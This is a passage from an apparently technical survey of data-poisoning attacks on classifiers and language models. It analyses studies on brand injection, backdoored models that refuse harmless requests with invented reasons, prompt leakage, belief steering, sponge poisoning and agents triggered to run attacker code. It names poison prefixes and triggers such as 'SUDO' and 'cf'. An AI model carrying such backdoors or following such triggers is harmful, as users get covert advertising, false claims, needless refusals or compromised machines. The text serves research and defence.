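Artelt and colleagues do poison the training data. Their target is the *counterfactual explanation*, which tells someone what to change to get a different decision. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been €5,000 higher. The size of the smallest sufficient change is the *cost of recourse*, and the attacker wants to raise it. In symbols, the attacker wants

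$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\phi}\big[\mathrm{cost}(x,\,h_{D\cup P})\big]>\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\phi}\big[\mathrm{cost}(x,\,h_D)\big]$$

where h_D is the classifier trained on clean data and h_{D∪P} the one trained with added poison. The distribution φ determines whose costs should rise. It may cover one person, a group or everyone the model refuses.

For example, suppose a classifier copies the decision of the nearest training example, and its training data contains a refused applicant with an income of €30,000 and an accepted one with €40,000. The boundary is at €35,000, so the refused applicant needs €5,000 more to reach it. If the attacker adds a refused applicant at exactly €35,000, the boundary moves to €37,500, and the extra income the first applicant needs rises from €5,000 to €7,500.

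For other models, the attacker uses the explanation tool to find what changes would get refused applicants accepted, then adds records of people with those improved characteristics to the training data and labels them as refused. This requires access to the model's predictions and a way to generate explanations, but no knowledge of the model's internals. Artelt and colleagues report that standard explanation methods and software are vulnerable.

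The explanation is still correct after this attack, unlike a manipulated partial dependence plot. The applicant does need €7,500 more, because the bank's model is now stricter. The model will also refuse anyone who earns between €35,000 and €37,500, so the attack may reduce accuracy somewhat and resembles a subpopulation attack on people near the boundary.

The cost of recourse, which is how much a refused applicant must change to be accepted, is closely related to the certified radius. For a linear classifier, both can be the distance from a point to the boundary. Moving the boundary away from refused applicants makes their refusals more robust and other applicants' acceptances less robust. Greater robustness can therefore harm applicants by making refusals harder to reverse.

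### Whether monitoring would reveal these attacks

Some of these properties are easy to monitor once a model is in use. A developer can calculate the certified radius, the ratio D and the cost of recourse from the model's decisions without knowing which were right, though D also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Calibration is harder to measure because it requires the correct answers.

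The test data must also be free of poison. In Tao's attack, the developer might receive a whole dataset from the poisoner and set part of it aside for testing. The weak features would be equally exaggerated in the training and test images, so the classifier would probably look robust until someone tried it on ordinary photographs.

Tests on clean questions would not reveal Zeng's backdoor, just as ordinary accuracy tests miss other backdoors. But some of its triggers are riskier for the attacker. "The answer is" is so common that a tester trying several prompt wordings could easily set off the backdoor by accident and notice the drop in confidence.

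A developer who finds a problem may not suspect poisoning. A ratio of 0.64 would fail the four-fifths rule, but unequal treatment in the original data could produce the same figure. In the artificial data, Solans's attack had the most effect where the groups already differed most, which is also where an innocent explanation would be most believable. The developer can reduce the gap without knowing its cause. Solans and colleagues mention using the attacker's own technique to do this, by adding "antidote" examples chosen to make the model fairer.

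## Making a chatbot mention a brand or refuse harmless requests

Some attacks on language models have the same goals as attacks on classifiers. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made models misjudge whether a text was positive or negative if it contained the phrase "James Bond", and a model with 3 billion parameters got nearly all such texts wrong. But most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer. If someone asks for dinner party ideas, thousands of replies would be acceptable, and an attacker gains little from swapping one for another. The attacker is more likely to want the replies to share something, such as the name of a restaurant chain.

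### The goal as a property of the answer

Let φ(x,y) be 1 if the answer y to the prompt x has the property the attacker wants, and 0 if it doesn't. Let T be the prompts the attacker wants to affect and O all other prompts. The attacker's objective is then

$$J=\Pr_{x\sim T,\;y\sim f(x,\theta)}\big[\varphi(x,y)=1\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\Pr_{x\sim O,\;y\sim f(x,\theta)}\big[\varphi(x,y)=1\big]$$

The answer is written as y ∼ f(x,θ) because a chatbot may respond to the same prompt differently each time. An attacker who wants the answers to remain useful could subtract a further term from the objective for any loss of quality.

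In *content injection*, φ is 1 if the answer contains the chosen content, such as a brand name or a link. In *induced refusal*, φ is 1 if the model refuses a harmless request. The formula also covers attacks that produce gibberish or slanted opinions, although a slant is harder to detect automatically than a fixed phrase.

The attacker also has to choose T, the set of prompts to target, which could be all prompts or only those on one topic, for one kind of task or with a trigger. A broad T affects more users but makes the developer more likely to notice.

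### AutoPoison: poison written by another model

In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried both goals with the broadest possible T, using a method they call AutoPoison. The attacker takes an ordinary instruction from a fine-tuning dataset and puts a sentence in front of it, such as "Answer the following questions and include 'McDonald's' in your answer". The attacker sends this to another language model, here GPT-3.5-turbo, and saves its answer with the original instruction. A model trained on enough of these pairs learns to mention McDonald's without being asked.

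The attacker needs no access to the victim's model. Using a model to write the poison is inexpensive, and Shu and colleagues suggest that it also makes the poison easier to learn, because the victim's model already predicts such text fairly well.

They fine-tuned three models from the open OPT family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Of the 52,000 examples in the dataset, they poisoned between 1% and 10%, or 520 to 5,200. They then gave the models about 15,000 instructions written by people and measured the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's at least once.

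The share rose with the amount of poison. Larger models were more susceptible because, according to Shu and colleagues, they generalise better. But with up to 5% poison, Llama-2-7B resisted the attack better than two other models of about the same size. A simpler attack, which inserted "at McDonald's" at a random place in each original answer, had less effect than AutoPoison. AutoPoison also worked for a YouTube link and for an invented brand, Snake Emporium, which had the largest effect of the four phrases tested.

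An attack counts as successful if the chatbot mentions the brand, even when the mention is inaccurate or bad advertising. One poisoned model put McDonald's first in a list of famous Swedish companies. Another, when asked for an unpopular opinion, gave the example that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) reuses the 5,200 poisoned McDonald's examples in a different attack. Quantization stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. The attacker trains a model that almost never mentions McDonald's at full precision but mentions the brand in up to 74.7% of its answers once a user quantizes the model. This attacker controls the training and publishes the model, so the figure is weak evidence of what the poisoned examples would do in somebody else's dataset.

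### Why fluent poison is hard to notice

Someone checking road-sign data can see that a stop sign labelled as a speed limit is wrong, but an answer that mentions McDonald's may be a good response to its instruction. The poison becomes suspicious only when someone notices that hundreds of unrelated answers mention the same company. A developer could find this pattern by counting brand names, but would have to think of doing so.

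Automatic quality measures may not help much either. Shu and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers to a standard set of questions out of 10. The original answers averaged 8.07, and those rewritten to mention McDonald's averaged 7.95. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, was 3.90 for the clean training answers, 4.86 for AutoPoison's and 7.38 for those with a phrase inserted at random. A filter for odd text would therefore catch AutoPoison less easily than the simpler attack.

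The evidence that the trained models kept their abilities is weaker. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.4% both before and after the attack. Guessing would score about 25% because each question has four options, so the model had almost no measurable knowledge for the attack to damage.

### Refusals that pass for caution

To induce refusals, Shu and colleagues put "Tell me why you cannot answer the following question" in front of each instruction. The resulting poisoned examples contain refusals with reasons that vary by instruction.

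Models trained on the poisoned data made up new reasons to refuse new questions. Asked which American state is the largest, one replied that it had no access to real-time information. Another would not explain how to fix an air conditioner because it had no access to the user's machine, and recommended a professional. Chatbots do have such limits, and developers train them to admit it, so a user could easily mistake these replies for normal caution. The first reason makes no sense, because naming Alaska doesn't require real-time information, but users may not stop to think about a chatbot's reason for refusing.

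The researchers measured success by counting *informative refusals*, which decline the request and explain why. They first kept only answers containing "as an AI", a phrase found in every refusal in the training data, so the count may miss refusals worded differently. They then used GPT-3.5-turbo to check whether each remaining answer was a refusal and gave a reason. Models trained on AutoPoison's data also refused new instructions. The middle-sized OPT model learned to do this fastest, so larger models were not consistently easier to attack this way. When the poisoned data instead repeated one stock apology, informative refusals fell as the poison rate rose, because the models learned to repeat the apology without giving a reason.

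Poisoned refusals are easier to find in the training data than brand mentions, because a refusal is meant to be unhelpful, while a brand mention can be part of a helpful answer. GPT-4 gave the poisoned refusals an average rating of 4.36, compared with 8.07 for the original answers. A developer who removed low-rated answers might catch much of this poison, though some unpoisoned answers also get low ratings.

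### Limiting the attack to a topic or a trigger

AutoPoison spreads its examples over random instructions, which is inefficient if the attacker cares about only one subject. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, instead wrote all the poison about the chosen subject. Their attacker picks a range of prompts T and a hidden instruction p, and wants the model to behave as follows:

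$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{response to } x \text{ with } p \text{ added} & \text{if } x\in T\\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For instance, T could be all requests for Python code, and p an instruction to insert a certain line into the code. In the main comparison, p was an instruction to be subtly negative about the topic. With 1% of the data poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 72% of prompts about OpenAI negatively, compared with 34.5% for the same share of AutoPoison data and 6% with no poison. For Joe Biden, 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the data, raised the share of negative answers from 0% to 40%. Ten times as many examples raised it only to 44.5%.

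Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, moved content injection to preference training and added a trigger. The attacker has another model rewrite the answer that people preferred so that it mentions a chosen name or topic, then adds "What do you think?" to the request. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of a public preference dataset and trained 22 models on it. The table shows how much more often three of them mentioned each target when the trigger was present, in percentage points above a clean model:

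| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 |

Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. A low figure doesn't show that a model is safe. Llama-3-8B seems to resist mentioning Tesla, since poisoning raised its mentions by only 5.6 points with one trigger. But the increase was 93.6 points when the trigger was "energy saving mode" and 96.6 when it was "SUDO". Triggers that don't fit the surrounding text generally worked better. However, an advertiser needs ordinary customers to type the trigger, and they are far more likely to ask "What do you think?" than to write "SUDO".

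The attack also had the side effect of making the model's answers less helpful, as rated by a model judge. The judge rated the clean Llama-3-8B's answers more helpful than the dataset's own 71% of the time, compared with only 49–56% for the poisoned versions' answers.

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, because the logarithm of the mention frequency f rises in a straight line with the poison rate r. Their own equations suggest otherwise. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, they find

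$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

which puts f at about 0.06% with no poison, 0.07% with 0.1% poison and 4.5% with 3% poison. The effect is therefore tiny until the attacker controls a few per cent of the data. The equation for Trump in the same model fits less well and gives a frequency above 100% at a 3% poison rate, so it can't be used to predict what happens there.

### PoisonForge: ten examples for one kind of task

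PoisonForge, the May 2026 benchmark by Sun and colleagues, ties the poisoned behaviour to a task and needs no trigger. For example, anyone who asks the poisoned model for a poem may get one that mentions Guatemala. GPT-4o writes the poisoned answers, another model rates how naturally the inserted content fits, and the attacker keeps the best of up to three attempts.

The ten poisoned examples are the only examples of the target task, because the 1,000 clean ones come from 20 other tasks. A dataset that already contained many ordinary poems would be a harder test of the attack.

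Sun and colleagues varied the content in two ways. The attacker may want a *fixed* string, such as "Guatemala", or anything from a *category*, such as any country in Central America. Each poisoned answer may also mention the content once or five times. At test time, a single mention counts as a success in either case. The averages for 12 models writing from a title, with poisoned answers of about 500 words, were:

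| Content | One mention per poisoned answer | Five mentions per poisoned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | 26.0% | 57.7% |
| Category | 21.1% | 50.4% |

Repeating the content roughly doubled the success rate. The repetition probably also makes the poison easier to spot, especially because the fixed strings were in capital letters.

Success rates varied widely between categories. With five mentions, the category attack succeeded 77.9% of the time for years, 59.4% for countries, 51.4% for animals and only 12.7% for people's names. The poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models went on to use an average of 39, so they had learned to include years in general, not just the ones they had seen. With names, they mostly repeated the two or three from the poisoned examples.

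For a fixed name, the success rate with five mentions was 50.4%. The benchmark's highest result, 91.5%, came from a model that had learned to mention any year. The lower figure is probably a better guide to the danger of hidden advertising, because an advertiser wants one particular brand mentioned and few attackers would profit from the mention of a year.

Some of the successes may not be due to poisoning. The fixed animal string was "birds", which many poems mention anyway. Sun and colleagues found that unpoisoned models never mentioned the strings on the benign tasks, but they measured success on different tasks. They also found that strings common on the web were easier to inject. This could be because models learn familiar content more easily, or because they would have used those words without poisoning.

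### Longer answers and where the content appears

Longer answers were harder to poison. With one mention of a fixed string, average success fell from 33.7% for 100-word answers to 26.0% for 500 words and 11.4% for 1,000. A single name takes up little of a long answer, so most of what the model learns from it is unrelated to the name.

Sun and colleagues then controlled where the string appeared in the poisoned answers. For one model, Qwen-2-7B, and answers of 1,000 words, the success rates were:

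| Position in the poisoned answer | "1997" | "Guatemala" |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 13.2% | 15.4% |
| First fifth | 45.6% | 55.6% |
| Last fifth | 32.2% | 43.8% |

They take this as evidence that the signal gets diluted when the string could appear anywhere in a long text. Placing the string in the last fifth also improved success, which suggests that a consistent position helps even when it isn't early. The model also tended to put the string near the beginning or end of its own answers, matching its position in the poison. Individual results were noisy, however. For example, with no rule about position, success for "1997" was lower at 500 words (4.4%) than at 1,000.

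Success also varied by task, averaging 38.8% when the prompt was only a title, 22.0% when the model expanded a short summary into a story, and 12.3% when it had to build a story around given facts. Advertising is therefore likely to work better when the user specifies less, because the model has more room to add the attacker's content.

### How the developer's training affects content injection

Most of these results depend on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original parameters fixed. In a comparison on three models, average success was 43.1% with LoRA but only 4.7% when the developer trained every parameter. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's influence in fewer parameters. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, which means larger training steps, so the comparison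 doesn't show which difference was responsible.

Training on the instructions as well as the answers also reduced the attack's average success rate, from 38.6% to 17.7%. Developers normally compute the loss only on the answers, so the model learns only from the answers, which contain the poison.

Standard tests would not reveal the attack. On average, 0.47% of answers to other tasks contained the chosen content, and scores on three general benchmarks changed by one percentage point. To detect it, a developer would have to ask for several poems and notice what they had in common.

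### Refusal set off by a trigger

Recent research also studies backdoors that make a model refuse instructions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, poisoned 20% of a 52,000-example dataset by adding a trigger to the instructions and replacing each answer with one of five stock refusals. They tested the models on 218 instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. "Accuracy" in the table is the share of instructions without a trigger that the poisoned model followed correctly. The clean Llama 2 model scored 57.8%, and the clean Qwen3 model scored 90.4%.

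| Trigger | Llama 2 7B: refusals, clean → poisoned | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: refusals, clean → poisoned | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "cf" | 3.2% → 87.6% | 48.6% | 2.8% → 42.2% | 70.2% |
| A sentence about a 3D movie | 5.5% → 86.7% | 45.0% | 3.2% → 85.8% | 78.0% |
| A fixed grammatical pattern | 33.0% → 87.2% | 48.6% | 8.7% → 88.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 0.9% → 87.0% | 16.5% | 1.4% → 35.8% | 58.3% |

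The clean Llama 2 already refused a third of the requests rewritten in the grammatical pattern, perhaps because the rewriting can make them hard to understand. In one example, it removes the question from a problem about a car's average speed. The 54-point increase is therefore a fairer measure of that backdoor's effect than the 87.2% refusal rate.

Several of the backdoors also badly damaged performance on ordinary instructions. With the writing-style trigger, Llama 2's accuracy on them fell by 41 points. The model probably had trouble telling GPT-4o's style from normal clear writing and refused many unaltered requests. A developer would notice that, and few attackers could supply a fifth of a dataset.

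These figures aren't comparable with AutoPoison's, because Kim and Lee count refusals without a valid reason, while Shu and colleagues count refusals that give one. A blunt stock refusal is enough to stop someone from using the model, but is more likely to make them complain than one that gives a reason.

The refusals were hard to remove from Llama 2 once it had learned them. Further training on 128 clean examples left the refusal rate for "cf" at 87.6%, though it reduced the rate for the writing-style trigger to 50.5%. In Qwen3, the same training reduced the rate for "cf" from 42.2% to 16.1% but hardly affected the rate for the grammatical pattern.

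An attacker who wanted to harm a competitor would need a trigger that the competitor's customers type anyway, such as the name of its product. Kim and Lee didn't test one, but Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) used something similar for a different goal in *ToxScreen*. Some of their collection of about 800 poisoned models respond negatively whenever a prompt concerns a particular famous person, with no added trigger. Others do the opposite of induced refusal and comply with harmful requests they would otherwise decline when the prompt contains a trigger such as "pls".

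Hughes and colleagues searched for planted triggers by testing which of about 24,000 random tokens set off the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first wherever the backdoor worked well, but they had included it in the list. A developer who suspected induced refusal could run the same search and count refusals of harmless requests. The search might find a single-token trigger such as "cf", but a list of single tokens can't include a trigger that is a grammatical pattern or a writing style.

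## Four goals tested in pretraining

An attacker who can post text on the web but can't change a developer's fine-tuning data has to poison the pretraining data, and the effect has to survive post-training. Researchers rarely tested this before 2024 because pretraining a language model is expensive. They usually poisoned a finished model through fine-tuning instead and treated the result as an approximation of pretraining poisoning. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on poisoned data. They tried to make the models write gibberish, repeat their prompts, comply with harmful requests, or favour certain products and false claims. Every attack except the one meant to make models comply with harmful requests still had an effect after post-training.

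### The set-up

The models were versions of OLMo, an open language model, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of OLMo's usual training text. The attacker, who did not know the model's design, supplied 0.1% of these tokens, or 100 million, at random places in the data.

The researchers then used clean data to turn each model into a chatbot. They fine-tuned it on helpful conversations and on safe answers to risky requests, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training without a separate scoring model.

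All the poison documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. Developers mark the two speakers with a fixed template, and the attacker couldn't know which template OLMo's developer would use. The documents therefore used the templates of five other models, including Llama 2 and Gemma.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of the data. They cite an estimate that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the site's regular snapshots. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of OLMo's data, so these edits could reach about 0.27% of the total. But this would take an enormous editing campaign, and the altered pages would have to get through the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier research for relying on sources like Wikipedia and ignoring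 how developers select data. It examines public discussion pages as another way to insert poisoned data.

### Gibberish after a trigger

In the first attack, each poison document showed a user typing the trigger and the assistant replying with 256 random bytes of text. To test the models, the researchers added the trigger to ordinary instructions and measured the perplexity of the answers with another language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For an answer of n tokens,

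$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\Big)$$

where p is the probability that Llama gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. If half the tokens have a probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.001, the perplexity is 100. The researchers counted any answer above 100 as gibberish.

After both stages of post-training, the poisoned models answered with gibberish up to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, their answers had about the same perplexity as those of unpoisoned models. Poisoning 0.01% of the data worked about as well as 0.1%, and the attack clearly persisted at 0.001%, or a million tokens. The researchers also tried 0.0001%, but don't claim that the attack persisted at that rate.

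This is probably the easiest of the four behaviours to teach, since any random text will do as an answer. The clean post-training data also doesn't contain the trigger, so it gives the model no examples of a normal response to it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* later reproduced the attack in models with up to 13 billion parameters, using as few as 250 poison documents. Instead of a chat, each document contained the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the effect during pretraining and did not test whether it would persist after realistic post-training.

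### Repeating the user's prompt

Companies often build products by giving a chatbot long instructions they want to keep secret, and prompts may also contain private information. In the second attack, the poison documents showed a user asking a harmless question followed by the trigger, and the assistant repeating the question word for word.

The researchers measured how much of a prompt x each answer y revealed:

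$$\mathrm{leakage}(x,y)=\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of } x \text{ and } y}{\text{length of } x}$$

A common subsequence is a series of tokens that appear in the same order in both texts, though other tokens may come between them. If an answer repeats 40 tokens of a 50-token prompt in order, the leakage is 80%. An attacker can ask more than once, so the researchers took the highest leakage from up to ten answers. This somewhat overstates the attack's success, because a real attacker wouldn't know which answer was the most accurate.

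Even an ordinary answer shares some words with its prompt, and people can often get an unpoisoned chatbot to reveal its instructions. The researchers therefore compared the backdoor with a handwritten request for the prompt, sent to unpoisoned models. The backdoor did slightly worse than the request in the 604-million-parameter model but better in the larger ones, and its advantage grew with repeated attempts. The larger models may have been more vulnerable because they were better at following instructions.

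The test is a little easier than actually stealing a company's secret instructions. The models had to repeat an instruction that came directly before the trigger, but a company's secret instructions normally come in a separate message at the start of the conversation.

### Complying with harmful requests

The third attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The poison documents showed an assistant complying with such requests. After post-training, the researchers used an automatic safety classifier to count unsafe answers, and the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than unpoisoned models did.

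In their 2024 preprint, Zhang, Rando and colleagues said that ordinary safety training had overwritten the backdoor. This seemed to conflict with an experiment by Hubinger and others, who planted backdoors through fine-tuning and found that later safety training mostly failed to remove them. In the 2025 conference version, Zhang, Rando and colleagues instead say that the models could not reliably produce the behaviour even before safety training, because it required coherent answers to the requests.

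The later explanation is more convincing. In a sample from the largest model before post-training, the answer starts off sensibly and soon turns into nonsense. After post-training, too, the poisoned models' answers often became incoherent when the trigger was present, so the failed attack acted somewhat like a weak version of the gibberish attack. The classifier looked only for unsafe content, so it wouldn't have counted most of these incoherent answers as successes.

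The result is therefore weak evidence about whether safety training removes such backdoors, because the models never properly learned this one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the goal may need more poison, and that poisoning pretraining alone may be an impractical way to achieve it. They also say that a more capable model might learn the behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* provides some support for this, since the researchers planted a similar backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fully trained chatbot, by poisoning its fine-tuning data. But that attacker had access to a later stage of training, and no further safety training followed.

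### Favouring a product or a false claim

The last attack was a form of belief steering and had no trigger. The researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs for factual comparisons. For products, they picked the favourite at random, such as Fitbit over Garmin. For facts, they always picked the wrong answer, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair. The researchers put 40 of these in the poison documents, always with an answer that favoured their pick, and kept the other ten for testing.

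For each test question x, they compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, one that favoured the attacker's choice (y⁺) and one that favoured the alternative (y⁻). The attack succeeded on a question if

$$p(y^+\mid x,\theta)>p(y^-\mid x,\theta)$$

The share of successes was higher than in an unpoisoned model for both products and facts, and in models of every size, but by no more than about 25 percentage points. The effect is much weaker than that of the gibberish attack, though it applies to every user who asks about the pair.

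The measure doesn't show how strong these preferences were, because it counts a tiny difference in probability as much as a large one. But the poisoned models could sometimes generate their own arguments for a false claim. When a user asked whether Texas was larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model answered no and supported this with a made-up area for each state.

The poison was also very repetitive. It contained only 4,000 different questions, which would come to 800,000 tokens if each made a 200-token document. To fill a budget of 100 million tokens, the attackers presumably used each question more than a hundred times. A developer who removed duplicates would eliminate much of the poison, although an attacker could have a language model write more variations. The test questions were new but covered the same pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that prefers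 Fitbit to Garmin would also prefer Fitbit to other brands. Later experiments have examined belief steering in more detail.

### How "denial of service" changed its meaning

Zhang and colleagues call their gibberish attack "denial of service". *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) had used the term for availability attacks, which lower a model's overall accuracy, as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes did.

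The gibberish attacker wants the model to keep working for almost everyone, which is the same kind of goal as making a road-sign classifier misread only stop signs that have stickers on them. The attack is effectively a backdoor, which may be why 0.001% poison was enough. Results about it therefore provide very little evidence of how easily someone could make a language model worse in general.

The harm is more limited than in an availability attack. A user who types the trigger gets a useless answer and can ask again without it. To deny service to other people, the attacker must get the trigger into their prompts.

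### A possible use for web publishers

Zhang and colleagues suggest using the trigger as a form of copyright protection. Many chatbots search the web and copy the pages they find into the prompt before answering, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. A publisher who didn't want chatbots to use its articles could put the trigger in them, and any poisoned chatbot that retrieved an article would produce gibberish instead of a summary. Unlearnable examples are meant to stop a developer from training on someone's work, whereas the trigger would interfere with a finished model that reads it.

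The idea has practical problems. The publisher would have to get enough poison into the pretraining data of every chatbot it wanted to block. Once a developer knew the trigger, it could delete it from retrieved pages. Anyone else who knew the trigger could post it in the comments on other people's websites and make chatbots fail there too. In the experiment, the trigger came right after a short instruction, so the results don't show how well the method would work when the trigger is somewhere in a long article.

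### Answers that go on too long

An attacker can also make a model expensive to run while keeping its answers accurate. The cost of an answer is roughly proportional to its length, but most chatbots refuse or stop early when asked for an extremely long one. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried 125 such requests on seven models, and each model's answers averaged under 2,000 tokens. They suspected that the models had learned this limit from fine-tuning data, which rarely contains very long answers.

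To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples through OpenAI's public service, for less than a dollar. Nine were ordinary, and the tenth paired a request to repeat something many times with an answer of the maximum length. GPT-4o's average answer to requests for repetition rose from 489 tokens to 16,384, the most the service allowed, regardless of how many repetitions the user wanted. Its answers to ordinary questions stayed the same in length and quality.

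The one poisoned example was a tenth of the dataset, and the model trained on it five times, so the experiment doesn't show what one example would do among thousands. The effect was also narrow, since poisoned examples that asked for a long article or a long piece of code did not produce answers of the maximum length. An attacker would have to keep sending requests for repetition, and the operator could respond by reducing the maximum length.

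Gao and colleagues also describe attackers who publish a tampered model. A model normally ends its answer with an end marker. These attackers leave the marker out of the poisoned examples, or change the training loss to make it less likely, so that the model keeps writing when a trigger appears. In agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, the same approach can cause endless loops or repeated actions.

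### Sponge poisoning

Sponge poisoning needs neither a trigger nor a special request, because it makes a model use more energy on every input. It exploits a feature of some specialised chips. Many of the intermediate values in an image network are exactly zero, and these chips save time and power by skipping multiplications by zero. Cinà and colleagues train the network to have as few zeros as possible:

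$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x,\theta),y\big)-\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in P}E(x,\theta),\qquad E(x,\theta)=\sum_{j}\frac{\varphi_j^2}{\varphi_j^2+\sigma}$$

The first sum is ordinary training on the whole dataset D, which keeps the network accurate. P is the part of the data for which the attacker controls the training updates, and φ_j is the j-th intermediate value. If σ is very small, each fraction is close to 1 unless φ_j is at or near zero, so E roughly counts the nonzero values. For example, with σ = 0.0001, a value of 0.1 counts as 0.99.

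The table shows results when the attacker controlled 5% of the updates. The energy ratio is a simulated chip's energy use with zero-skipping divided by its energy use without it. A ratio of 1 means that zero-skipping saved no energy.

| Images and network | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Energy ratio, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.3% → 90.6% | 0.749 → 0.915 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 88.0% → 87.6% | 0.689 → 0.889 |
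| German traffic signs, VGG-16 | 93.3% → 90.9% | 0.708 → 0.948 |
| Celebrity portraits, VGG-16 | 77.1% → 79.6% | 0.627 → 0.978 |

For the portraits, energy use rose by 56% and accuracy improved slightly. That increase is close to the most this attack can cause, because it can only cancel the saving from zero-skipping. It would do nothing on a chip without this feature. The extra energy could still matter for a battery-powered device or a system that has to respond quickly.

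A customer who tested only accuracy would miss the attack. Measuring energy use might not reveal it either, because the normal ratio varies with the network and the images. The owner can repair the network by training it with the sign of λ reversed, but has to pay for the extra training.

Sponge poisoning is closer to the original meaning of denial of service than triggered gibberish is, because it affects all users. But it is not data poisoning in the strict sense, since the attacker changes the training loss and not the images or labels. The attacker could be a contractor hired to train the network.

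### How far the pretraining results carry over

The models in the four-goal experiment were weaker than ordinary OLMo models because they learned from only about 5% of the usual data. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained one. This weakness matters most for the jailbreak, which required coherent writing. The effect of size is also hard to judge because all five models learned from the same 100 billion tokens, so the largest had the least training for its size. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability, except for prompt theft.

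They did not test any filters either. A filter for strange text might catch the gibberish documents, but the prompt-theft and belief documents are in normal English. However, all the poisoned documents look like chat transcripts, which a developer could search for.

A later experiment found that poison doesn't have to look like a chat. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the earlier paper, again used 100 billion tokens and 0.1% poison. They tried to make an agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer when a trigger was present. Some of the poison imitated chats. The rest was ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that stated the connection between trigger and action as a fact. After pretraining, the models went through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data.

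The table shows how often the prose worked. The researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a prompt as a success if the agent took the action at least once.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File paths containing a company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Imitation chats did far worse, at 3.2% and 0% for the two triggers in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that chats teach a way of responding, which clean chats in post-training can replace, while prose teaches a claim that nothing in post-training contradicts. If so, the four-goal experiment may have underestimated some attacks by using only chats. But its gibberish attack persisted almost completely with chats, so the best form of poison probably depends on the behaviour the attacker wants.

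The figures look high because a prompt counts as a success if the agent takes the action in at least one of 32 attempts. An agent that took the action 8% of the time on every prompt would score about 93%. An 8% rate is still alarming for an action that could hand over control of a computer. Success rose with model size in every version of the attack, and fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning hardly weakened the strongest backdoor.

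All these models are small, and few outsiders can afford to poison and pretrain a larger one. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that developers put harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data and check whether they survive. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of English and French language models, describes a similar test in which the developers added two triggers that make the model switch from English to French or German. It reports that both still worked after training on trillions of tokens.

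## Changing what a language model favours or believes for every user

A propagandist would usually gain little from a backdoor, because the people they want to influence won't type the trigger. Belief steering affects everyone who asks about a subject, but a one-sided or false claim has to compete with all the other training data on that subject. A backdoor largely avoids this problem because clean data rarely contradicts what a model has learned about a rare trigger. In the 2024 pretraining experiment with four goals, belief steering had a much weaker effect than using a trigger to make the model produce gibberish.

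"Belief" is shorthand here. Researchers measure either which of two claims is more probable under the model or which claims appear in its answers, and poisoning may change one without changing the other.

### Preferring one company to another

In July 2026, Graf and colleagues measured how much of a planted preference remains after fine-tuning. Their attacker posts poisoned text as comments on public web pages. The researchers estimate that about 0.13% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, could carry such comments into training data.

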